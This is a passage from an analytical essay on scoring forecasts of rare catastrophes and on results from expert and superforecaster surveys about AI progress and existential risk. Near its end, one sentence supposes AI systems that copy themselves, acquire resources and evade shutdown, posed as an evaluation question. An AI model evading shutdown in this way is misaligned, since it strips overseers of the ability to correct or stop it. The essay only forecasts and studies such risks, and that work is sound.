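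A tournament could gather evidence faster by asking about many different rare events. The table shows how many independent questions it would take, on average, to reach 20-to-1 evidence against a forecaster whose probabilities are all ten times too low.

| True chance of each event | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21 |
| 2% | 106 |
| 0.1% | 2,100 |
| 0.01% | 21,000 |

IARPA's tournament included a few hundred questions over four years. Asking two thousand questions about unrelated one-in-a-thousand events would be expensive but not unreasonable. But there aren't thousands of independent great wars or severe pandemics to ask about, and skill at predicting smaller rare events may not carry over to them.

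### Judging forecasters by the disasters that happened

Judging forecasters only by whether they foresaw disasters leaves out the quiet years. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila, Italy. Three years later a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter because they had not warned the public, and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

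In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use this case to introduce the problem that if people evaluate forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy. They demonstrate it with a simulation in which each outcome is the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster can see and a larger part that nobody can. An uninformed forecaster always predicts the average, which is zero. An "extremist" always adds 2.5 to the skilled forecast.

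| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. In those cases the outcome averages about 2.1, mostly because of luck, and the skilled forecast averages only 0.7. The extremist adds 2.5 to the skilled forecast, which brings its average to about 3.2. It is therefore too high by about 1.1, while the skilled forecast is too low by about 1.4.

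Lerch and colleagues found something similar in real data when they compared four statistical models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The best growth forecasts over all quarters came from a model that let volatility change over time, but in the weakest tenth of quarters a simpler model with constant volatility did better. When the comparison covered only quarters of high inflation, all four models appeared to forecast inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense.

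Giving disasters extra weight encourages forecasters to overstate the risk, though less than scoring only disasters does. If a catastrophe counted ten times as much as a quiet year, Clara would get her best expected Brier score by saying 17 percent while believing 2 percent. If only catastrophes counted, she would score best by saying 100 percent. Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2011 that multiplying any proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper.

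The safe procedure is to group cases by what the forecaster predicted, as a calibration check does, rather than by what happened. Grouping by outcome made Denrell and Fang's intuitive forecasters look good. The dilemma is mild when outcomes are easy to predict, because a forecaster who can foresee most of what happens beats the extremist even on the extreme cases, but wars and recessions are hard to predict.

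### Why no score can pick out the right tail

Even if an evaluator avoids this mistake, uses a proper score on every case, and asks for complete probability distributions, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved this in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*. The expected score is the average over all possible outcomes, so the result is not due to bad luck in a small sample.

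The proof mixes two distributions. Let G be the true distribution of losses and F one with a fatter tail. A forecast M gives F a small weight λ and G the rest:

M = (1 − λ)G + λF

Large losses are so much more likely under F than under G that, far enough into the tail, nearly all of M's probability comes from F. M therefore has F's tail index rather than G's, however small λ is.

It remains to show that M still scores well when G is true. Imagine for a moment that outcomes came from M. Because the score is proper, M would then do at least as well on average as G. But a share 1 − λ of those outcomes would come from G, and on these M does worse than G. It would have to make up the loss on the remaining share λ, which come from F, and on those no forecast does better than F. Writing S(A, B) for the expected score of forecast A when B is true, with lower scores better, this gives:

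S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)]

The last bracket does not depend on λ. As λ shrinks, M's disadvantage therefore goes to zero, while its tail index stays wrong.

If G is a Pareto distribution with an index of 3, F is one with an index of 1.1, and λ is one in a thousand, then M overstates the probability of a loss above 1,000 times the smallest loss by a factor of about 500, and the expected loss from such events by a factor of about 3,700. But M gives every possible outcome at least 99.9 percent of its true density, so its log score is worse by at most 0.001 per outcome. After 1,000 outcomes, the likelihood ratio against M is at most 2.7.

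The opposite error, forecasting G when M is true, matters more to Taleb's argument and is just as hard to detect. If 1,000 outcomes are drawn from M, there is a 37 percent chance that none comes from its fat-tailed part.

A tournament cannot solve this problem by asking for the tail index and scoring the answer. The true index drops from 3 to 1.1 as soon as λ rises above zero, but the difference in expected score between answering "3" and answering "1.1" changes linearly with λ. The difference favours "3" at λ = 0 and "1.1" at λ = 1, so at some λ in between the two answers have the same expected score, although only "1.1" is correct.

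Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, object that the same argument would rule out scoring ordinary features of a distribution, such as variance. If each draw from a bell curve with a variance of 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of coming instead from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000, the variance doubles, but a thousand observations would almost certainly show no trace of the change. Statisticians don't conclude from this that scores are useless for comparing forecasts of ordinary quantities. No score can test a forecast where there are no data without an assumption about how the unseen tail relates to the outcomes already seen.

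The analogy is not exact, because as the added part becomes less likely, it must also become more extreme to keep the variance wrong, whereas any fixed fat-tailed part makes the tail index wrong, however unlikely that part is. But the objection is right that the limit lies in the evidence rather than the scoring formula. It also applies to Taleb's preferred method, because extreme value theory makes exactly this kind of assumption.

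Brehmer and Strokorb concede that the tail index is often used only to estimate something else. A bank or insurer may only want to know its value at risk or the average loss beyond it. An evaluator can score value at risk on its own, and can score the average loss if the forecaster reports both.

### Scoring a whole distribution

Asking for probabilities at several thresholds already brings a forecast closer to the exposure, and a full distribution takes this to its limit. The usual score for one is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold x:

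CRPS = ∫ (P(X > x) − 1{outcome > x})² dx

The second term is 1 if the outcome exceeded x and 0 if it did not. Unlike a single Brier score, this sum has no upper limit. If a forecaster gave a 2 percent chance to a loss above $1 million, each additional million of actual loss beyond that adds at least $960,000 to her score. A loss of $50 million thus worsens her score far more than a loss of $2 million, a difference that Taleb said binary scores could not capture.

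Under the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), one huge outcome can dominate a forecaster's record, as it can dominate a trader's profit and loss. If the tail index is 1 or lower, as Cirillo and Taleb estimated for pandemic deaths, even a forecast that matches the true distribution has an infinite expected CRPS. Scoring the logarithm of the death toll avoids this, but then confusing 1,000 deaths with 10,000 counts as much as confusing 10 million with 100 million.

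The CRPS also gives more weight to places or topics where the numbers are larger and harder to predict. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues developed a rescaled version for extremes, which they applied to rainfall and to water levels in the Great Lakes. They reason that towns have adapted to the extremes usual in their area, so accuracy matters equally everywhere. That makes sense for drains and dams, but less for comparing terrorism with pandemics, where an error about the larger toll matters more.

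### Giving more weight to high thresholds

A score can focus on extremes and remain proper if the evaluator assigns weights to thresholds in advance. The threshold-weighted CRPS can, for example, add up only the Brier scores for thresholds above 1.64, which 5 percent of outcomes exceeded in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues. This again ranks the extremist last, with a score of 0.575. But it barely separates the skilled forecaster (0.018) from the uninformed one (0.019), whereas the ordinary CRPS gave them 0.46 and 0.57.

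Another of their simulations drew outcomes from a distribution with a fat upper tail and compared two imperfect forecasts of it. One was a bell curve. The other was better because it mixed the bell curve equally with the true distribution. With 100 outcomes, tests based on the weighted score favored the bell curve more often as the threshold rose. When no outcome exceeds the threshold, the forecast that gave less probability to exceeding it gets the better score, as David does after ten quiet years.

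The unweighted log score often did as well as weighted scores, or better. Neyman and Pearson showed in 1933 that when one of two distributions is true, the most powerful test between them uses the likelihood ratio over all the data. The difference between their log scores is the logarithm of that ratio. Ordinary outcomes also help show which distribution is right, and a weighted score discards much of that information. But ordinary outcomes help in judging the tail only if the two distributions tie the tail to the middle, as a bell curve does. If a forecaster adds a small chance of disaster to an otherwise ordinary forecast, ordinary outcomes don't show whether that chance is right.

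### An index for rare warnings

Many warnings are plain alarms without a probability. Tetlock's side had acknowledged that its usual measure of discrimination stops working as events become rarer, and weather forecasters had the same trouble with storms. The statisticians Ferro and Stephenson proposed a remedy in 2011, the extremal dependence index. If h is the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, the index is

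(ln f − ln h) / (ln f + ln h)

The index is 1 for a forecaster who catches every event and 0 for one whose alarms are no better than chance. Suppose a forecaster catches half of all storms with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, and a quarter of the much rarer severe storms with a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent. The hit rate minus the false alarm rate falls from 0.49 to 0.25, and would approach zero for still rarer storms. The index is 0.74 in both cases because it measures how fast the hit rate shrinks relative to the false alarm rate.

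For the hypothetical superforecasters in Tetlock's reply, the index falls from 0.45 when they catch half of all threats to 0.32 when they catch 9 percent with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Under that model, their skill does decline as they reserve alarms for the most threatening cases.

Like the hit rate, the index ignores the size of the events, and it is unreliable when there are few of them. A forecaster who predicted three of five disasters could have a true hit rate between about 15 and 95 percent.

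### Calibration in the tail

In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) showed that Brehmer and Strokorb's result also holds when several scores are used together. They propose using two comparisons to check directly whether the forecasts are reliable above a high threshold.

One check is whether extremes occur as often as forecast. If a forecaster gives a 2 percent chance of more than 10 mm of rain on each of 1,000 days, there should be about 20 such days. If there are 30, the ratio of observed to expected days is 1.5, and she has underestimated the risk. The other check is whether the extremes are as severe as forecast. If her forecasts imply that half of the days above 10 mm will also exceed 14 mm, but 24 of the 30 do, the tail of her forecasts is too light. A forecast can pass either check and fail the other. A forecaster can also be well calibrated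 overall but badly calibrated in the tail, if her errors cancel out across the whole range but not at the top.

Allen and colleagues tried this on 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. They corrected a weather model's output with either a logistic distribution, which has a light tail, or a generalized extreme value distribution, which can have a fat one. The logistic version's average CRPS was about 1 percent better, so choosing by score would have favored it. But its tail was much too light, so it underestimated heavy rain and failed both checks at 10 and 15 mm.

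The other version did far better, though not perfectly. At 10 mm, the test of severity gave a p-value of 0.01 (the chance of a mismatch at least that large if the forecasts were reliable), and at 15 mm the test of frequency gave 0.04. These tests treat the observations as independent, but neighbouring stations often get the same storm, so the p-values overstate the evidence against both versions, although the logistic version failed by so much that this makes little difference to its result.

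The method needs a lot of data. Hannaoui (2026), in *Assessing the Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Forecasts*, applied it to forecasts of US flu hospitalizations. In 56 weeks, only about one observation per location lies above the 99th percentile, so he pooled the states, and many of his comparisons use the 75th percentile, which a quarter of all weeks exceed. He reports that simulations needed roughly 100,000 observations to confirm tail calibration at the 95th percentile and above, even when the forecast was exactly right, which is a couple of hundred times the number of questions in IARPA's tournament.

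Even so, some of the flu models received similar scores despite different tails, as in the rainfall study. Tail calibration generally worsened as forecasts reached further ahead, although it appeared to improve in one neural network. Hannaoui also describes work from 2025 that penalized models for poor tail calibration during training. Their tail calibration improved, but their overall calibration and accuracy got worse.

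### Risks that leave nobody to keep score

No amount of waiting would show who is better at forecasting human extinction. If Clara and David were forecasting it, nobody would be left to record the row of the table in which Clara wins. A proper score works only if it applies to every outcome. If forecasts are scored only when humanity survives, the best forecast is always a zero probability of extinction, which is the forecaster's dilemma in reverse.

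In 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock set out a programme for judging existential risks to try to work around this problem. They begin with the trade-off between rigour and relevance. A question about next year's vaccine budget is easy to score but barely relevant to extinction, while a question about extinction is relevant but hard to score. They also want to reward explanations that help other people predict better, encourage honest reports about which measures would reduce a risk, and choose scoring rules and ways of asking for probabilities that suit such risks.

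Short-range indicators, such as skirmishes in the South China Sea, are one way to gain rigour, but their value depends on how closely they are linked to the catastrophe. Another tool is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what a separate group of skilled forecasters will say. It gives feedback within weeks and penalizes careless answers. But if the other group is going to say 0.2 percent, Clara scores best by saying the same, whatever she believes about the risk. The method measures how well people predict informed opinion, so it is a good guide to the risk only if informed opinion is accurate. Sempere also complains that such chains of forecasts add "layers of indirection" and work for the organizers.

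Sempere also points out that if a high estimate leads a government to prevent a catastrophe, the forecaster looks like an alarmist. Organizers could instead ask for the probability of catastrophe if nobody acts, but that question can't be resolved once somebody has acted.

### Asking for very small probabilities

All of these methods depend on people being able to express a belief such as 1 in 10,000, and there is reason to doubt that they can. In a survey of the public, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, found that estimates of existential risk depended on whether it asked for a probability or for odds. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among experts, who had already thought about the risks,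 and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but it is a guess, and these two groups' estimates matter most.

A reader commenting on the plan to *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests asking for answers in the form "1 in x", or asking people to compare one risk with another. The difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 is easier to see than the difference between 0.1% and 0.001%, which both look like almost nothing. People can compare risks without producing a number, but a comparison gives a probability only if the frequency of the other event is known. The reader also proposes measuring how well each forecaster handles small probabilities and giving less weight to those who handle them badly.

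No test of these formats from 2025 or 2026 seems to have been published. Researchers could run a first one without waiting for a catastrophe, by having people estimate the yearly chance of being killed by lightning or in a plane crash and seeing which format brings them closest to the known statistics. This would show who is fluent with small numbers, but not who is right about an engineered pandemic, for which there are no such statistics.

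## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its first results, 2022 to 2025

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the chances that various disasters would kill much or all of humanity. It was a large trial of some of the ideas in the programme for judging existential risks that Karger and colleagues had set out three months before it began. Participants also answered questions that would resolve within a few years, so the tournament was the first direct test of whether people who are accurate about the near future tend to hold any particular view of extreme risk.

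Ezra Karger, the economist who directs the institute's research, describes the tournament's origins in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The philosopher Toby Ord had published a table of his own estimates of existential risks in *The Precipice*, and many people cited them although they were one man's opinion. After COVID-19 began, some people claimed to have predicted it. Karger and Tetlock found no systematic record of what a large group of experts and good forecasters thought about such risks.

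### Four months of argument

The tournament had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some accounts swap these figures, but the full report lists 80 experts by field: 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general. The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 percent had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long taken extinction risks seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

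Everyone estimated the risk by 2030, 2050 and 2100 of extinction and of a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity within five years. Each person also received a random selection of 45 shorter-range topics, such as AI test scores and spending on the largest AI training run. The institute counts 172 questions in all, presumably because many topics came with several dates.

The forecasters first worked alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage the organizers merged these teams, and in the fourth each team saw the others' forecasts. Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation during the tournament.

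The organizers could not reward forecasters in 2022 for accuracy about 2100, so they used other incentives. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organizers also gave bonuses to people who both argued persuasively and predicted other participants' forecasts well, using the reciprocal scoring that Karger's programme had proposed.

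### An eightfold gap on extinction from AI

These were the median forecasts for 2100. In the rows about a single human cause, "experts" means specialists in that subject.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
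| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about the same |

The two groups agreed about asteroid impacts (last row), for which the geological record gives a base rate, so the experts did not simply exaggerate every small probability. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Karger suggests that part of the disagreement may come from general beliefs about how fragile the world is.

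Months of argument left the AI experts and the superforecasters far apart. The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI fell from 6 to 3 percent, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. The gap in percentage points halved, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high. Some of the experts' decline may not have come from persuasion, since 51 percent of them dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been less worried to begin with.

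In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions where no result would ever show them to be wrong. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if everyone had reasoned carefully. Someone who thinks a far more capable AI would be hard to control in 2070 has no particular reason to expect unusual test scores in 2024.

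Other answers support this second explanation. The median expert expected "advanced AI", defined in the question by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2060. But the AI experts gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave only 2 or 3 percent. The groups disagreed much less about AI's future abilities than about its effects on the world, and the questions that resolve early are mostly about abilities.

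The institute's survey of the public casts some doubt on all these small probabilities, because people's estimates changed with the wording. Several hundred people first gave a median of 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. After the institute showed them eight or ten known small probabilities for comparison, their median fell to 1 in 30 million. Some respondents seem to have picked the lowest number on the list to mean "very unlikely". As of September 2024, the institute had not tried this on the experts or superforecasters. Both groups gave 0.004 percent for natural causes, which suggests that they were more comfortable with small numbers than the public was, but their estimates of 3 percent and 0.38 percent might still change with different wording.

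### Surprises in both directions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results AI systems actually achieved:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
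| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these had been four yes-or-no questions, the experts' average Brier score would have been about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. The forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people outside the field followed language models closely.

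The experts were less wrong on all four outcomes, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the outcomes were independent. If they were, the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour would be about 65 to 1, because the experts rated each outcome two to four times as likely as the superforecasters did. But all four depended on the general pace of AI progress, so someone who underestimated that pace would have missed them all together, as economists did with the recessions of 2008 and 2009. If the four are treated as a single surprise, the ratio is only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

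Spending on AI probably surprised both groups as well. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the experts expected $65 million. In September 2024, Karger thought both figures would turn out too low and the superforecasters would be further off.

On climate technology, both groups erred in the opposite direction:

| Outcome in 2024 | Domain experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
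|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters were closer on hydrogen and carbon capture, although their figure for carbon capture was still about 30 times too high. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, both on these technologies and on AI, but they were more accurate only on AI.

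### Level with each other, and no better than a trend line

Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across all resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. A typical one would rank at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

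Individual participants did not beat either of two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate, which gave weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule but not that it beat the trend rule.

The institute attributes the rules' success to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, and others were about slow-moving quantities that kept following their trends. Neither rule can anticipate a break in a trend. The comparison therefore shows that participants added little while most of the measured trends continued, but not how they would have done if more had broken.

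### No link between accuracy and alarm

The institute then sorted participants into four groups by their short-range accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the size of the estimate were close to zero for every risk it examined, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

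Karger had predicted a year earlier that the results would be "muddy", because the short-range questions measured narrow indicators with little connection to how AI and its regulation would develop over 50 or 100 years. His team had already compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and had found hardly any short-range questions on which their median forecasts differed much. When both groups give the same forecast, the outcome can't show which group is more accurate.

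A near-zero correlation can also hide a real relationship. The dropout rates suggest that about 110 people finished the tournament, and in a sample that small, chance alone regularly produces correlations of up to about 0.19 in either direction. Luck also affects the accuracy scores. If only a quarter of their variance comes from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25), which is too small to distinguish from zero. The institute's finding therefore rules out a strong link between measured accuracy and beliefs about risk, but not a moderate link between skill and those beliefs.

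The test also had little power to detect an effect of skill, because nearly all the participants were good forecasters by ordinary standards and differed little in skill. The public sample offers more contrast, since its members were much less accurate on short-range questions. Their estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI was 2 percent, between those of the two expert groups, so it doesn't suggest that poor forecasters lean towards either alarm or complacency.

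None of the 38 outcomes was an extreme event, which should have helped participants who see little danger anywhere, as any quiet period would. The AI questions favored participants who expected rapid change. These two effects may have partly cancelled out, in which case the correlation reflects the mix of questions more than anyone's judgment.

### Three readings of the result

The institute correlated forecasters' accuracy with their beliefs about extreme risks, and nobody knows which of those beliefs were right. People who share Taleb's view can take the result as confirmation that accuracy on ordinary questions is no guide to judgment about tail risks, but showing this would require knowing that the accurate forecasters were no closer to the true risk than the rest. If the true risk of extinction caused by AI were close to the typical estimate, the accurate and inaccurate groups could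 have the same median even though skill had helped people reach it.

The evidence fits better with the view that the test was too weak to tell, because it had few questions, the groups scored almost the same, and no disaster occurred that could be scored. Neither group's short-range record gives a reason to prefer its estimate of the AI risk, which was 3 percent for the experts and 0.38 percent for the superforecasters. Karger advises checking whether a decision would change if one used the other group's figure. A precaution that would remove the AI risk is justified on either estimate if it is worth taking at any risk above 0.1 percent, but only on the experts' estimate if it requires a risk of at least 1 percent.

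The AI questions may also have required subject knowledge. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions in fairly ordinary times, and when a field is changing quickly, specialists may see things that a careful generalist would miss. The AI results fit this explanation, but the climate results count against it, because the climate specialists knew more and did worse. Enthusiasm for one's own field would explain both results about as well as knowledge does. Even if the AI experts did understand the technology better, their expected date for advanced AI would deserve more weight than their estimate of extinction, because people who agreed about AI's near future disagreed about whether it would kill people.

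Other good forecasters also disagree with the superforecasters about AI. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that Samotsvety, a small forecasting group, and the forecasting site Metaculus both did exceptionally well in Scott Alexander's 2023 contest, and that both put the probability of an AI catastrophe higher than the average superforecaster did. The commenter admits that these are few cases and that the forecasters belong to overlapping communities. Still, these cases make it harder to argue that accuracy itself leads people to low estimates.

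### What 2030 could settle

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. The clearest disagreement among them is over whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the domain experts 9 percent. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91), so only a yes would be strong evidence about which group forecast better. The result also depends on how Bostrom uses the term "artificial general intelligence", whose meaning is disputed.

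Several other questions would show whether AI has begun to change the economy, such as the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of American output from software and information services. These are closer to what the groups disagree about than test scores are. The questions on hydrogen costs and carbon capture will show whether the specialists remain too optimistic about climate technology. A question about international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths can't show which group is more accurate, because both predicted about two by 2030.

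The institute also hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on extinction. A later project gives reason to expect slow progress. It asked 22 people how their estimates of the risk from AI by 2100 would change if various events happened by 2030. One group put the risk at about 25 percent and the other at 0.1 percent. On average, they expected the answer to even the best of these questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

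A large change was still possible despite that average. One question was whether an independent evaluator, such as the testing organization METR, would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics gave this about a 1 percent chance, so it hardly affected what they expected to believe in 2030, but they said that if it happened they would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1 percent. The superforecasters in the original tournament had made a similar commitment. When asked to assume that artificial general intelligence or a comparably transformative AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI, which would bring it to at least half of the experts' 3 percent.

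## Forecasts of AI progress while the trend held, 2024 to 2026

Most of the 2022 tournament's questions are still open, but newer surveys have asked about AI only a year or two ahead. Their questions have resolved during a period of fast and fairly steady progress, when a forecaster could do well on many questions by extrapolating the past trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants in the 2022 tournament did not beat this kind of extrapolation. A good record from these years may therefore be weak evidence of who would recognise a break in the trend.

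### Two lines through one point

METR's best-known measure of progress is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's January 2026 table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. That estimate was rough, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

A forecaster who extrapolated the trend since 2019 would have expected the horizon to double about every 207 days, or every 89 days if they extrapolated only the faster growth since 2024. Anthropic released its next model 73 days later.

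| Time after Claude Opus 4.5 | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 73 days | 410 minutes | 565 minutes |
| One year | 18 hours | 91 hours |

Both predictions for day 73 lie well inside the starting estimate's interval, so the next result could hardly show which was right. METR put the new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, above both predictions. If that estimate was as uncertain as the first and the errors were independent, it favours the faster line by only about 1.6 to 1. The two predictions would take almost eight months to differ by twice the uncertainty of such a comparison. By then the faster line would predict 34 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

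Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index and finds that progress sped up in April 2024. The best score then rose by about 15 points a year, nearly twice as fast as before. In early 2025 this faster trend was less than a year old, so forecasters who wanted to extend the trend had to decide which rate to use. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says he could not tell whether the faster rate would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the two. They turned out too low. Halfway was reasonable for someone who thought the two rates equally likely, and it would have been too high if progress had slowed again.

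### What 421 people expected of 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI developments, invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI and the organisers analysed the results. Most entrants came through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and they were unusually bullish. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

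| Benchmark | Best score early in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

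On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30. The entrants could not predict individual benchmarks precisely, but they were clearly right to expect large gains on every benchmark.

Extending a trend line also took judgment. On RE-Bench, entrants who relied on past rates of improvement reached different forecasts, apparently because they had measured the rate differently. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's o3 model suddenly raised the best score from 2 to about 24 percent. Before o3's result, the median forecast was around 30 percent below the eventual score, and afterwards it was around 10 percent too high. The largest error was on Cybench, where some entrants argued that the test was hard and did not extend its trend, while others expected companies not to disclose high scores that might bring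 them scrutiny.

The survey also included yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median entrant gave this a 60 percent chance for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts averaged a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50 percent each time. Many entrants had doubted that models would give non-experts much help with biological weapons. The weapons question was one of the few close to a catastrophic risk, and the benchmark trends were little help in forecasting it.

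Revenue was a larger surprise. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which explains only part of the miss. Many entrants expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even from Epoch's corrected figure of $6.4 billion, that would have produced at most $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold, and people who extrapolated the earlier trend missed the acceleration.

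Some entrants also gave 80 percent intervals, which should contain the result four times out of five. On the five benchmarks, 70 to 87 percent of the intervals contained the result, which looks like good calibration. On revenue, only 58 percent did. But everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same result, so a hundred intervals for revenue amount to one test of whether this group makes its intervals wide enough to allow for surprises.

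The most useful evidence on who would handle a break in the trend well comes from comparing people with different long-run views. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The second group scored slightly better on the benchmark questions, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.39). A year of results could not show which group forecast better, even though they disagreed about whether AI would transform the world within five years.

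Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, had earlier built a well-known model for predicting when AI would transform the economy. According to a retrospective by Scott Alexander, her model was close on spending and on the price of computing power but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, when the true figure was about 200 percent. She had taken the lower rate mainly from a paper about progress on an old image-recognition task. Projections from the two rates differ by a factor of 2.3 after one year and 65 after five, so this error would have had little effect on a forecaster's score in a one-year survey. Cotra had named algorithmic progress as the part of the model she was least sure of, but a single date for transformative AI would not have conveyed that uncertainty.

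### A panel that expected too little

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks about 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public for AI forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the early forecasts were for far less progress than the heads of AI companies predicted. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement among them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so the panel's median does not show how widely opinions vary.

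Two of the clearest early results have already passed the panel's medians, and a third came close with more than seven months to go:

| Question | Median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026 | 14% (experts) | 33% by about the end of 2025 |
| Task length completed 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
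| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

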